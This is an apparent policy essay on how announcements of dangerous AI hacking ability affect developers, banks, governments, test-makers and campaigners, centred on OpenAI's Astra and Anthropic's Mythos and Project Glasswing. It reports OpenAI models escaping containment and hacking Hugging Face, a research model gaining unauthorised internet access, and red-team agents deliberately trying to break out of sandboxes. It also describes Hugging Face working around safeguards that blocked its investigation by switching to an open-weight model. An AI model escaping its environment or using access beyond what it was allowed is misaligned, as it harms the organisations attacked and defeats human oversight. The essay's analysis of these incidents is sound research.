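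The incident was only part of the cause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and in its post it gave a second reason, the early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The incident explains the first restrictions, which came straight after the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the threshold, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, clearly in response to the capability finding. OpenAI links the two-week pause to both the incident and the finding. Measurement therefore helped slow training, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

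The August changes didn't prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, and used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, and corrected versions have since been released. Here OpenAI deliberately drew out a dangerous ability and used what it learned to make its own systems and other people's safer.

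By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations hadn't agreed to take part in any test, and a slower training schedule at OpenAI doesn't compensate them. A test can also lead to restraint without a break-in. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet the finding about its abilities still led to stricter monitoring. But the delays would probably have been shorter if OpenAI had been responding only to a worrying test result.

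## Who gains when a dangerous ability is announced

A worrying test result can both slow a developer down and bring it customers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Within days, banks, payment companies and government agencies were asking to use it.

### Defenders left out of the first group

Project Glasswing gave the model, and free credits for using it, to only about 50 organisations, and others soon tried to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names three Indian companies that had asked for access by 17 April: Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns the payment service Paytm. India's national payments body was also seeking early access, according to Retail Banker International, and the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to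 have the model to keep competition fair.

Nagel's argument suggests how a restricted release can increase demand. A bank without the model has to worry about both attackers and competitors whose systems are now safer than its own. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several US banks with access and the rest of the industry trying to catch up.

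Anthropic's rivals could meet some of this demand. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that European banks, software companies and governments still couldn't test their defences against Mythos. Days earlier, OpenAI had shared its own specialised hacking model with EU authorities.

Safeguards on American models led at least one defender to use a Chinese model instead. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It had a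 reason to publicise the story, since its business is hosting open models. But anyone using a model to investigate a break-in has to give it similar material, so tighter limits on American models can increase demand for models with looser ones.

### How much defence the access bought

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count, most of them in software that the partners maintained themselves. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

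Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without publishing details. They can check more of Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of this work and a ledger showing the status of individual flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines the dashboard with two counts by the security company VulnCheck, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

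| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard's higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whatever its status in the ledger. By that count, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%.

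Even the higher figure leaves a long queue. Maintainers released 208 patches in about two months, and at that pace they would need more than three years for the other 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the reports are wrong and patches come later than reports. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything.

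Checking possible flaws takes skilled people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 and was short of people to do the rest. Sending unchecked reports moves that work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but of low severity. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare the two ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

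VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in appearing to correct a famous rival source. Its strongest evidence against the danger is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That might mean either that the flaws were never very useful to attackers or that defenders repaired them in time.

Most defenders don't seem to have lacked a better model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the dashboard's total after seven months. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code. Cornelißen's company, which runs a tiny competing search, says it checked each of the 120 flaws it reported and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Glasswing probably did a good deal to protect companies like Mozilla that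 had staff ready to make repairs. Open-source projects might have benefited more from additional paid reviewers and maintainers than from wider access to Mythos.

### Governments that wanted the model for themselves

US agencies began asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude the company from military work as a supply chain risk. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported on 16 April that some agencies wanted to join the group of testers. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury could use the model to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

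Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Mythos. The agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and Axios' sources didn't know which it was using Mythos for. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems. By the end of the month, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described draft White House guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain label.

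Officials who wanted the model also had a reason to keep others from using it. Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says officials feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the government. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says they were also worried about misuse. Anthropic disputed the shortage, and Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes it as saying that "compute is not a constraint". Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government is limiting a model because it is dangerous or reserving it for its own agencies.

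Not all the agencies got what they wanted. CISA, which helps defend American civilian networks, had to wait about two months for full access to Mythos Preview, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the successor model, Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

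### Demand that existed before the announcement

The armed forces wanted advanced AI long before anyone tested Mythos. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). After the two sides fell out, a defence official told Axios that talks continued only because "these guys are that good".

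The Pentagon then replaced Anthropic with other AI companies, and by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other leading models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake when the leading model could change every month. Military demand on this scale evidently doesn't depend on one company's warning, though most of this work isn't hacking.

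The US Army's Project Griffin is closer to the ability that Anthropic announced. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October to support the project. The Army would have needed faster defences against attackers with AI even without Anthropic's announcement, but the news about Mythos may have made the project easier to fund.

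The announcement is a more likely cause of the requests from banks and payment companies, which hadn't used Mythos, knew about it mainly from Anthropic's warning, and asked for access almost at once. But its effect was smaller than the number of requests suggests. If Anthropic had put Mythos on sale, many of the same companies would have bought it, and there would have been no articles about them requesting access.

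The announcement may also have led people to look for flaws they could have found earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in their software, and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the 2025 level. Epoch AI warns that the increase could reflect a sharp rise in spending on the search, including Anthropic's credits, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. If so, the announcement helped defenders by persuading them to use an ability that was already on the market.

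Nobody knows how those organisations would have behaved without the announcement, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the rush it caused. The announcement probably explains much of the rush's timing, but less of the underlying demand.

### Danger as an advertisement

Developers can benefit from a frightening result because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is usually also very good at programming. Leicht argues that this gives companies a reason to promote alarming findings, and that they have some control over which findings appear because they decide which evaluators get access and what to feature in a system card. Journalists and social media also reward alarming findings, since something a model can do makes almost as good a headline if the model does it in 1% of trials as in 50%. This gives evaluators a reason to prefer dramatic tests of ability to duller studies of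 how often a model misbehaves.

Critics made this accusation about Mythos. One administration official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to find allies in government, and that the tactics were "succeeding". VulnCheck's researcher wondered whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, saw "elements of a publicity stunt" and compared the launch with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous. People later welcomed much stronger models. The article added that Anthropic's caution might still be justified, and that a company has little to lose by waiting while its model is ahead.

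Anthropic answered the complaint about missing evidence by citing the usual deadlines for disclosing flaws. Publishing its best examples earlier would put users at risk. People can check some claims later through its ledger, where Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a different result would reveal that Anthropic had changed the text. A hash can't show that the flaw was real or serious, and by November most of the descriptions were still secret.

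Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws, the skill behind the thousands of discoveries in Anthropic's publicity. The danger was real, but the most quotable numbers partly reflected how much money Anthropic and its partners had spent.

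A true warning can still help sales. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities and tools. The same post promoted Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was considering new fundraising partly to pay for running Mythos at scale. The publicity also drew the attention of officials who then opposed wider access. A company that cared only about sales would have had to expect such opposition to do little harm to its business.

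### The people who make the tests

Test-makers also gain from new abilities, because each one needs a new test. Some of their money comes from developers. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the hacking tests on which Mythos Preview did best. Older tests had become too easy to distinguish it clearly from GPT-5.5, so the new ones gave the public a better measurement and also helped Anthropic advertise the model. Anthropic's support doesn't make the scores wrong, and a rival's model later got a perfect score on one of the two tests.

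Epoch AI, whose analysis of Mythos was fairly sceptical, has itself taken money from a developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

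The skills needed to write a good test are also useful for training AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced Mechanize, a company he had started with two former Epoch colleagues. It builds simulated work tasks that AI companies can use to train and test agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. All three clearly moved from measuring AI to making it more capable. But Epoch mainly studied trends and general abilities, so their move is weak evidence of how often specialists in dangerous capabilities do the same. Mechanize's founders also wanted automation for its own sake, and could have started such a company without having worked at Epoch.

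Commercial ties can weaken a campaign for limits even when nobody misuses them. Leicht cites Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who helped draft California's SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI testing. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced support for the bill. Donations avoid that problem, and METR has shown that evaluators can attract a lot of them. However, donors can't give an evaluator access to unreleased models.

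### Who can keep up the pressure

Announcements of dangerous abilities also mobilise people who want limits, including campaigners such as ControlAI, the five senators who asked for public standards in August, and the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who wanted training to stop.

| Group | Money | Access to unreleased models | Reason to stay involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales and investment | Full | Each new model has to pay for itself |
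| Defenders | Security budgets, some free credits | Selected partners only | Attackers get better models too |
| Governments and armed forces | Public budgets | By agreement or pressure | Rival states |
| Test-makers | Donations, public money and fees | By agreement | Old tests become too easy |
| Campaigners | Donations | Usually none | Their mission |
| Legislators | No budget of their own for this | Usually none | Voters, among many other issues |
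| Worried employees | Salaries from the developer | Often extensive | Personal conviction, at some risk to their jobs |

The groups that want a dangerous ability have more money and better access than those that want to limit it, and they get something specific each time they succeed, such as a contract or a repaired browser. A limit on training protects everyone a little, so few people have a strong personal reason to spend years arguing for it. Employees of AI companies know the most about the models, but they depend on the companies they would need to criticise.

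Government power matters as well as money and access. The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in a day, and a legislature can bind every company at once. But officials and defenders often want access limits that exempt them. They can support a restricted release like Glasswing as long as they have access. They have much less reason to support slower training, which would also delay the next model they hope to use.
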